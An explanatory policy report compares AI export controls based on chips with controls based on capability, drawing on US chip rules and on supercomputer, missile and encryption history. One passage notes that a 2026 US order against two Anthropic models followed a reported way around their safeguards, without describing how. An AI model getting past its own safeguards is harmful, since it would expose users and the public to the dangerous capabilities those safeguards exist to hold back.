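# Export controls on AI: limits on capability compared with limits on chips

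## What an AI export control can restrict

An export control is a government rule that limits what people and companies may send out of a country or hand to foreigners. The United States built its modern system in the 1940s, first for arms and soon for civilian goods too. Much of that system now deals with "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. AI is dual-use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began the current US controls on AI chips with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule cites China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to track its own citizens.

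A government can restrict the inputs to AI, above all chips, or the finished system, with a rule that depends on what the system can do. It can also limit how much computing a customer gets, or keep checking on chips and models after the sale. Most of the evidence is American, because the United States has restricted chips since 2022 and briefly restricted two models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. China has begun to restrict AI exports too. In October 2026 it added 23 AI technologies, including large models and AI agents, to its catalogue of prohibited or restricted exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

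### From chip to hosted service

Making an AI model starts with chips, and a government can restrict exports of chip design files, finished chips and the machines that make them. A company such as Nvidia designs chips in the United States and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, so a chip can reach Shanghai without passing through the United States. Finished chips are the most convenient target because they are physical objects, laboratories can measure their speed, and few firms design good ones. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Nvidia, Google and Amazon together accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

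Assemblers then build the chips into servers. A rule covering only loose chips would be easy to evade, so the US control list has one entry for the chips and another for computers that contain them. The trade in servers is large. Aivres, the California subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, reportedly shipped more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia equipment to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026.

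A developer in Beijing can log in to servers in Thailand, train a model there and take home only the result, without moving any chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of something close to this in July 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes rented computing as the easiest way round the chip rules. A government can respond by controlling the sale of chips to the data centre, its choice of customers, or the amount of computing each customer gets. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined all three in a rule of November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipment.

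A training run is a process, so there is nothing to stop at a border. It turns data and instructions into weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A government can still ask who ordered the run, what the model is for, and how much arithmetic the run used, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). In May 2025, BIS addressed purpose by warning exporters that supplying chips to train models for Chinese parties could break existing rules if the exporters had reason to know of a prohibited use, such as military intelligence.

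A control on model weights restricts the export of the AI system itself. The weights are a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Sending a copy abroad leaves the original where it was. For a while, the United States required a licence to export the weights of the most heavily trained models, under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but BIS never enforced the requirement. The rule excluded open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download. The stated reason was to support innovation, and a licence could in any case do little about a file already on the public internet.

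Most people who use AI send prompts to a hosted model and never handle its weights, and lawyers disagree over whether the provider exports anything when the model answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 734.13 Export* covers shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States. It also covers releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country, but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat reply is a poor fit for "release", because the user sees neither weights nor source code and because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

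The opposing argument starts from distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If access lets a rival copy the model's ability, access starts to look like release. The Harvard essay replies that the regulation exempts object code even though engineers can, with much labour, reconstruct source code from it. This reply assumes that distillation is laborious too, but US officials and AI firms accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. Whatever the courts decide, a government that acts at this stage is restricting accounts, by controlling who may log in and from where. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats such access as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

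### The legal tools

US dual-use controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes a system centred on the Commerce Control List, which gives each item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a description and a reason for control. An exporter looks up an item's ECCN and checks it against the destination to find out whether the sale needs a licence.

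A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. The Commerce Department handles applications, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy may object. The agencies have 90 days to settle disputes unless one appeals to the President. Trusted buyers can get "validated end-user" status, a standing approval that replaces individual licences. BIS opened this status to data centres abroad in October 2024, but also wanted assurances from the host country that the technology would be secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Anyone who exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines, paid the maximum fine of $252 million in February 2026 over shipments worth about $126 million.

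Each licence requirement comes with a review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer, while under a "presumption of denial" they refuse by default. Some lawyers describe this presumption as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). However, BIS has approved licences for blacklisted companies that were subject to it. Blacklisting does not stop all exports to a company either. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences, worth $61.4 billion, for the Chinese company Huawei.

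List entries describe an item, while end-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with it and end-user controls on who the buyer is. End-use and end-user controls can both reach goods that are not on the list, which is why officials call some of them "catch-all" controls. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a blacklist that includes Huawei. Another requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement. Many of these controls depend on what the exporter knew or had reason to know, so how thoroughly the exporter checked matters a good deal.

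The foreign direct product rule lets the United States regulate a chip shipped from Taiwan to China. It applies US rules to a foreign-made item if the manufacturer used certain US technology, software or equipment to produce it. BIS expanded the rule in 2020 to cut off Huawei's chip supply, and later extended it to advanced chips and chip-making machines generally. Under a separate *de minimis* test, a foreign product comes under US rules once its controlled US content exceeds a set share, typically between 10 and 25 per cent.

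If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to the person's home country, even though nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 applications for deemed exports, about 4 per cent of its caseload. About 44 per cent of these applications concerned Chinese nationals.

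BIS publishes its general rules, and companies can usually comment on them. It can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Three makers of chip-design software reportedly received such letters in May 2025. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the same form, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them.

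### Component-level and capability-level control

A component-level control is an export rule that applies to a part, such as a chip, based on its technical specification. A capability-level control applies to an AI system based on what it can do. The simplest version sets a capability ceiling, which is a stated level of ability above which exporting a model is banned or requires a licence. "Capability-level calibration" is a loose label for proposals of this kind, not a legal term or the name of a single scheme.

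The Congressional Research Service's timeline of US chip-related controls from 2022 to 2026 lists many component-level rules but no capability ceiling. The order against Anthropic comes closest to one, since the American Action Forum traces it to official concern about the models' cyber abilities and a reported way around their safeguards. But the order applied only to two named products, so another developer could not have used it to judge whether its own model was too capable.

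A compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a duty or licence applies, falls between a limit on chips and a limit on capability. Some thresholds count the total arithmetic in a training run, in FLOP; the AI Diffusion Rule used 10^26 operations. Others measure installed computing power. The US measure for that is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. The November 2026 rule adds up TPP across a data centre. Because TPP is a rate, a cluster that stays under a TPP limit can still reach any FLOP total if its owner runs it long enough. Both measures are proxies for what the resulting model can do, more direct than the specification of one chip but less direct than a test of the model.

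Lifecycle monitoring means continuing to check the location, user and use of a chip or model after a company sells or releases it. It works alongside limits on either chips or capability. A regulator can ask where a chip is running or who is logging in to a model.

How strict a control is does not depend on which approach it follows, since either kind can be a ban, a licence requirement or a duty to report. A component-level rule can also be finely tailored. Tang and Tran describe the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip that BIS made available in January 2026, which come with laboratory testing, a volume cap, customer checks and disclosure of remote users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that for some sales to US-owned buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil, the exporter only has to file a report. The Anthropic order applied to two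 specific models and only required a licence for foreign users, but Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

### Three tests

Risk alignment is how closely what a rule restricts matches what is dangerous. A rule can fail to restrict dangerous things, as critics said of the first chip limits after Nvidia sold China a version with slower links between chips and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on it. A rule can also restrict harmless things. An order that shuts out every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, shuts out a great many people who pose no danger.

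A rule is enforceable if a government can detect violations and act on them. Even a precise rule may be hard to enforce. For example, a licence that limits a chip to civilian work in China depends on inspections there, which BIS has had trouble carrying out. Restrictions on a hosted model look easier to enforce because the provider can see every account and close it, but the provider still has to know who is behind it.

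Market access covers who may still lawfully sell and buy under the rule, and with how much cost and delay. Foreign availability connects this test to the other two. It is the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent item from a source the control does not reach. Congress has directed the government to consider it since 1969 because, as Fergusson and colleagues point out, when foreign availability is high, a control makes domestic firms lose sales without keeping the item from the buyer. Market access also depends on the buyer's government. In November 2026, an estimated 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval.

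### Main US steps, October 2022 to November 2026

The dates of the main steps below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the exact days of the Anthropic order come from Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip limits and extends licence requirements to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad.
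- October 2024: BIS opens validated end-user status to data centres worldwide.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and widens the foreign direct product rule.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and the first control on model weights.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, made for China, and at first refuses one.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
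- August 2025: BIS allows H20 sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates, then suspends the change in November.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 12 June 2026: Commerce requires Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
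- 30 June 2026: Commerce withdraws the Anthropic order.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, weights control included, and restricts remote access to advanced chips.

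## How to set the level of an export control

An export control that sets a numerical threshold needs a reason for that threshold. In the 1990s US officials repeatedly had to choose one for supercomputers, and the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a group at Stanford University to work out a method. The group's report, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), started from three premises: some military problems need a very powerful computer, some country of concern has the scientists and industry to use the results, and governments can in practice keep such computers away from that country. If either of the first two is false, there is no reason for the control, and if the third is false, the control won't work.

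### The two bounds

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from the hardware with a standard formula. Setting the level of the control requires finding two points on that scale.

The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get despite the controls, either by building it or by buying it on a market too big to police. Which markets are too big to police is partly a matter of judgement. The Stanford group considered how many units the maker had sold, how small and cheap they were, whether resellers handled them, and whether a buyer could add processors later without the maker's help. They assumed that a successful computer can no longer be controlled about two years after its launch. This gave a lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995.

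The dangerous uses set the upper bound. The group asked American engineers for the smallest machine on which they could usefully do a given job, then looked up its rating. "Usefully" often depends on time, since breaking a code may be worthless if it takes a month. One cluster of jobs began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and, for a country with data from past tests, simulating nuclear blasts.

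A limit between 4,200 and 7,000 was therefore defensible in 1995. A lower limit would have required licenses for machines that buyers could get anyway, and a higher one would have freed machines for sensor and radar work from control. A cautious government would set the limit near the bottom of the range to control everything it could. A government that cared more about trade would set it near the top, because hardly any dangerous use needed a machine within the range. Goodman and colleagues suggested plotting computer sales and dangerous uses on the same scale, then setting the limit above a cluster of sales but below a cluster of dangerous uses.

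The range changes over time. The group expected the lower bound to reach about 4,800 MTOPS in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. At 7,600, an export limit could no longer protect the sensor and radar work, so the government could only protect the applications at 10,000. The control loses its basis once no dangerous use is left above the lower bound. By 1995, a large share of the roughly 600 US military research applications in the study already needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and a first-generation nuclear weapon needed no computer that a government could hope to control.

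These figures are less certain than they appear. If a computer model becomes uncontrollable after one year instead of two, a limit of 5,000 is nearly obsolete by 1996. The upper bound is also based on American practice, and engineers with poor hardware may find cleverer methods that need less computing power.

### Why the supercomputer limit kept rising

The United States and Japan, then the two main makers, first agreed to coordinate supercomputer exports in 1984. They kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines until 1991, when they replaced it with a numerical performance threshold. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) covers most of what followed.

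| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
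| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence. Tier 2, which included South America and much of Asia, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and its limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, got almost nothing. The tiers roughly apply the second premise, that the buyer must be able and likely to do harm with the machine.

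The control threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in under eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. Ordinary commercial chips drove the rise. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the 2002 change reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of them rated about 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004 a new desktop computer rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, around or above the level at which a Chinese university would have needed a licence in 1996.

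So officials were tracking the lower bound. They did much less about the upper one. In GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), auditors working for Congress objected that the Stanford group had studied only American military uses, although its brief included the capabilities of the countries of concern. Goodman's answer was that the government did not collect the data. The executive branch raised the limits anyway, without a threat assessment of its own. Nor could officials explain the limit of 2,000 for military buyers, which sat well below the level that the Stanford group had called uncontrollable. (There is a possible defence: refusing a known weapons laboratory is easier than policing a whole market. Nobody seems to have offered it.)

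In June 1998, a Department of Energy study of nuclear uses found that the computing power useful to a weapons programme varied by country. China's programme stood to gain the most from better computers, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. After their tests that May, India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS because they had test data to feed into them. An emerging nuclear state could manage with personal computers. The upper bound therefore differed between China and an emerging nuclear state, and a single limit for all of tier 3 could not suit both.

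The auditors also criticized the lower bound, writing that the Stanford group had offered no empirical evidence that machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control and that its criteria were vague. One criterion, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult, ranged from 200 to several thousand. The complaint about the method is fair, but the forecast held up reasonably well. In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, pointed out that machines above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as the group had predicted. That is a weaker test than the 7,600 forecast would have been.

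In their second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They easily found military uses for fast computers but struggled to find one that was very important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that denying controllable hardware would seriously hold back.

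### What a rating of one machine leaves out

MTOPS measured the theoretical speed of a single computer. Two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in memory and in the speed of the links between processors, and only one of them might fit in an aircraft. Some military jobs, such as defending a ship against missiles, need a small, rugged machine that works in real time. Code-breaking can be divided easily among many ordinary computers, and in 1995 Goodman and colleagues stopped using it as a basis for any limit.

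Clustering, which means linking many cheap computers to work on one problem, made this worse. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit for China was 28,000, and called the whole system ineffective for that reason. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory cautioned that running a cluster is harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the operators have to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Some problems also could not be split up. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster was therefore not equivalent to a 70,000-MTOPS supercomputer, though it was close enough for many purposes.

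A buyer could also order a machine just under the limit and add more processors later. The 1998 auditors found no evidence that a country of concern had done this with American machines. They still recommended that the government consider rating each computer at the highest performance it could reach.

After-sale checks were supposed to make up for gaps in the performance threshold. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government of any sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and gave the government ten days to object. It also required an official to visit every such computer after delivery. The officials could confirm that the computer was there but not what it was being used for, and they had no training in computers. China allowed no visits until 1998. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding, some of them for computers that no longer needed a licence.

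In one case of diversion, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained American computers without a licence. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. After two years of talks, Russia moved the computers to a commercial centre in the same closed city.

### Foreign availability and leakage

The lower bound can rise because foreign firms sell an equivalent product or because a country's own exports leak. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, only the first counted as foreign availability, which required an unrestricted foreign supply large enough and good enough to make the control ineffective.

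By this test the computer limits looked sound. The 1998 auditors found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to obey American rules. The main rivals were in Japan and Germany, which had similar controls. India had built a supercomputer from commercial chips, partly out of annoyance at the conditions attached to an American one. US officials thought it reached only about 2,000 MTOPS, and that China's confirmed machines reached about 2,500.

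The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. It considered worldwide availability instead, which included American computers that passed through resellers to buyers nobody had checked. The two sides were talking about different problems, which need different remedies. A government can deal with foreign suppliers by persuading their governments to adopt the same rule, as Washington did with Tokyo in 1984. It can deal with leakage through resellers only by tracking its own country's goods, but some exporters were recording the reseller as the final user. A bill before the U.S. Senate in 2000 would have settled the argument in the exporters' favour by freeing from control any item that had either foreign availability or mass-market status.

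### Missiles: a limit on the finished system

The United States and six allies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its members agree that, with rare exceptions, they will not export any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The payload is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the range is roughly the distance that matters in a regional war. In the Stanford terms, the limit is an upper bound taken directly from the dangerous use.

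The regime also lists parts, because a buyer could otherwise import a missile in pieces. The strictest category includes rocket stages, large engines and guidance sets, and the limits for these parts are also based on performance. A guidance set falls in this category if it can bring a missile to within a distance of the target equal to 3.33 per cent of the missile's range. A longer second list covers materials, smaller components and test equipment, and members decide case by case whether to export them.

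An exporter could try to evade the limit by advertising a short range or a light payload. Members therefore have to consider the trade-off between the two, since a rocket will usually fly farther with a lighter payload. They also calculate the maximum range, with full tanks, and ignore any restriction the seller has added. The auditors wanted the same principle applied to computers.

The main limit in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range, has kept the same numbers since 1987. A limit based on payload and range needs less revision than one based on chip speed, because payload and range do not double every thirteen months. But there has also never been a consumer market in ballistic missiles to push up the lowest workable limit, so the regime's stability is not good evidence that performance limits generally last longer. The limit came under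 strain when a wider market appeared for large surveillance drones, which it also covered. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to buyers whom Washington had turned away, and in 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour under the looser rules. The members also had to revise the regime's definition of danger. In 1993 they extended it to chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than 500 kilograms, and added rockets with a 300-kilometre range and any payload to the second list.

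### Encryption: an exact limit with no room underneath

US encryption controls used an exact measure, the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find by brute force as a 40-bit one. Key length is a technical specification, but if the rest of the design is sound, it is also an almost direct measure of how well the product performs.

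In the early 1990s American firms could readily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages, so the limit reflected what those agencies could break. Others could soon break such keys too, and the exported products then failed to protect the customers who bought them. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a longer, 56-bit key in less than three days.

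Meanwhile, the lower bound could rise without limit. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption, and an American program called PGP had been circulating on the internet since 1991. Copying it was free and required no factory. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of any key length to most buyers, generally after a technical review, and kept only a small part of the old system. The precision of the measure had made no difference, because no limit on exports would have kept foreigners from getting strong encryption.

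### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI chips are in one respect a better target for export controls than the computers of the 1990s were. Very few firms can design or manufacture a leading AI chip, whereas dozens made personal computers and workstations. The lower bound for chips may therefore rise more slowly than it did for workstations. However, the present chip limits still rate hardware, as MTOPS did, and will need regular revision.

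The upper bound is harder to find. An engineer who simulates nuclear blasts can name the smallest computer that can run the simulation, because the program already exists. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI system that breaks into networks, since developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training. The upper bound also changes fast. In eighteen months, the best public AI models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, according to British government figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Goodman and colleagues had assumed that military applications change more slowly than hardware, and thought they might need less frequent review.

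Setting the limit on the model itself avoids guessing how much computing a dangerous ability needs, but it brings back the problem that made the encryption controls fail. An open-weight release can raise the lower bound in a day, whereas the Stanford group had allowed two years for a computer to do so.

The missile regime rates a rocket by its maximum range with full tanks, which follows from its fuel, engine and weight. British and American government testers took the same approach to AI models in July 2026. When they compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American ones, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. But users can get more out of a finished model later by giving it better tools or further training, so a test before export gives a minimum for what the model can do, not the maximum that a capability ceiling needs.

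## Chip controls and how they draw the line

The United States has put most of its effort into controls on chips. It set the first limits in October 2022 and has revised them several times since, twice after Nvidia designed a chip to fit just under them.

### The case for controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for starting with chips. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, compares computing power with the other inputs to AI, mainly data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but chips are physical objects and have four properties that help a regulator.

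Large groups of chips are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. In 2023, only about 140 data centres were in the same size class as the one Microsoft built in Iowa for this work. But an observer who finds such a building still does not know what is running inside it.

Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. And chips are quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and laboratories can measure them.

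Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

They rate computing power "high" on all four properties. They rate a trained model "high" only for concentration, "medium" for excludability and "low" for the other two, which is a serious problem for any rule that applies to models. They also argue that rules on the use of a model come too late to be enough on their own. A single copy runs on relatively little hardware, so officials can't expect to find every copy, and someone who steals the weights won't follow the rules.

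Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms reduce the computing that a given ability requires, and that a small specialised model can be dangerous without many chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is getting shorter. The history of the US rules shows another difficulty, which is that a chip's speed is easy to measure, but a chip has several speeds and the regulator has to pick the ones that matter.

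### How to calculate a chip's rating

The US limits for AI chips are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The entry relies on total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in its current form in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. Chip makers count it as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP can be calculated by multiplying the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet by the bit length. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast, so the rating is the same. Datasheets often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes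 that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but BIS doesn't count that speedup.

The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density calculation includes only the area of processor silicon with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar ones.

The table applies both formulas to five Nvidia chips. Speeds and silicon areas are Nvidia's published figures, including 826 mm² for the A100 and 814 mm² for the H100. The exception is the H20, whose speeds come from the trade press and whose density assumes the same area as the H100.

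| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillions/s) | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

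The first version of 3A090 applied only to chips that met two thresholds. A chip's processing performance, calculated with an earlier version of the TPP formula, had to be at least 4,800. Its combined data transfer rate to and from other chips, across all inputs and outputs except those to memory, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send such a chip to China and presumed it would refuse applications.

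The A100 met both tests, exceeding the first threshold by only 4 per cent, which suggests that officials chose the thresholds to cover that chip. The published reasoning lists military uses but does not link any of them to the 4,800 threshold. In the Stanford group's terms, the rule had no explicit upper bound.

The link test made sense because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips that must constantly swap results, and slow links leave the processors waiting. But a chip was controlled only if it reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the rule by staying below either one. Nvidia kept the H100's processor for the H800 and cut the chip-to-chip links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. With about 128 more for the ordinary connection to the host computer, the total was about 528, below the threshold of 600. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800 in China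 without a licence under 3A090, even though it had more than three times the TPP of the A100, which the rule kept out.

Engineers can partly work around slower links by arranging a training run so that its chips communicate less. DeepSeek, for example, trained on H800s. Within a year of setting the limit, BIS concluded that chips the limit didn't cover could provide "nearly comparable" training ability.

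### October 2023: density replaces the link test

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and divided 3A090 into two tiers. A chip falls in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

It falls in the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it has either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
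- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H800 was now in the upper tier regardless of the speed of its links to other chips. The density tests addressed a different workaround, in which a buyer orders many small chips instead of a few large ones. If a designer used the H100's technology, at a density of 19.4, to make smaller chips, each could measure no more than about 82 mm² to stay under a TPP of 1,600, and a customer would need ten of them to match one H100. That route remains open, but someone has to connect the chips, and packaging them as a single chip would not avoid the limit because their TPPs would add up.

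The other way to avoid the controls is to make a large chip that is slow for its size. At a TPP of just under 2,400, a chip falls outside both tiers only if its density is below 3.2, so it must measure at least 750 mm². Ordinary lithography machines can print a single piece of silicon of up to about 850 mm². A manufacturer can therefore make such a chip, but it has to use nearly the largest possible piece of silicon for modest processing performance.

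Nvidia did so with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2. Measured by TPP, the October 2023 rule worked rather well, since the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could freely sell to China fell from about 15,800 to 2,368.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

The H20 was a better chip than one would expect from its TPP. 3A090 put no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor reads its own memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 had. The link test had also been dropped, so Nvidia could restore the links to 900 gigabytes per second.

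Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is running. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The upper limit on writing speed for one user is therefore nearly a fifth higher on the H20, although the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

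That example favors the H20. A company serving many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic then becomes the limit again. Processing a long prompt also takes mostly arithmetic. TPP is a fair measure of a chip's value for conventional training but a poor measure of its value for running models. Verdict (2025) similarly described the H20 as no match for Nvidia's best chips in training but suitable for inference (running a model). The division between training and inference is less clear than it was in 2022, because some current training methods have a model write many answers and learn from the good ones, so memory bandwidth helps with training too.

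Memory has been a bottleneck for some time. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* describes how memory speeds improved slowly while processors improved significantly, and calls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind in AI chips, expensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted that memory in December 2024. The text of 3A090.c in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, but excludes memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. A Chinese chip maker needed permission to import the memory by itself, while a Chinese cloud company could still buy an H20 with the same kind of memory already attached.

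The government closed this gap by letter. According to a securities filing by Nvidia, officials told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The limit was defined by the H20's performance instead of a number, so a designer needed the H20's specifications to work out where it was.

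### A separate test for chip factories

Another weakness of TPP is that a manufacturer may not know a chip's TPP. A foundry such as TSMC makes chips to a customer's design and may have to rely on the customer's claim about how fast they will run. In January 2025 BIS therefore required foundries and packaging companies to presume that a chip made with modern processes (the "16/14 nanometre" generation or later) belongs in the upper tier and is meant for data centres.

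They can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's TPP and density, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100, for comparison, has 80 billion. The foundry or packaging company can estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the only scheduled increase to any threshold in 3A090.

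### January 2026: a second line, much higher up

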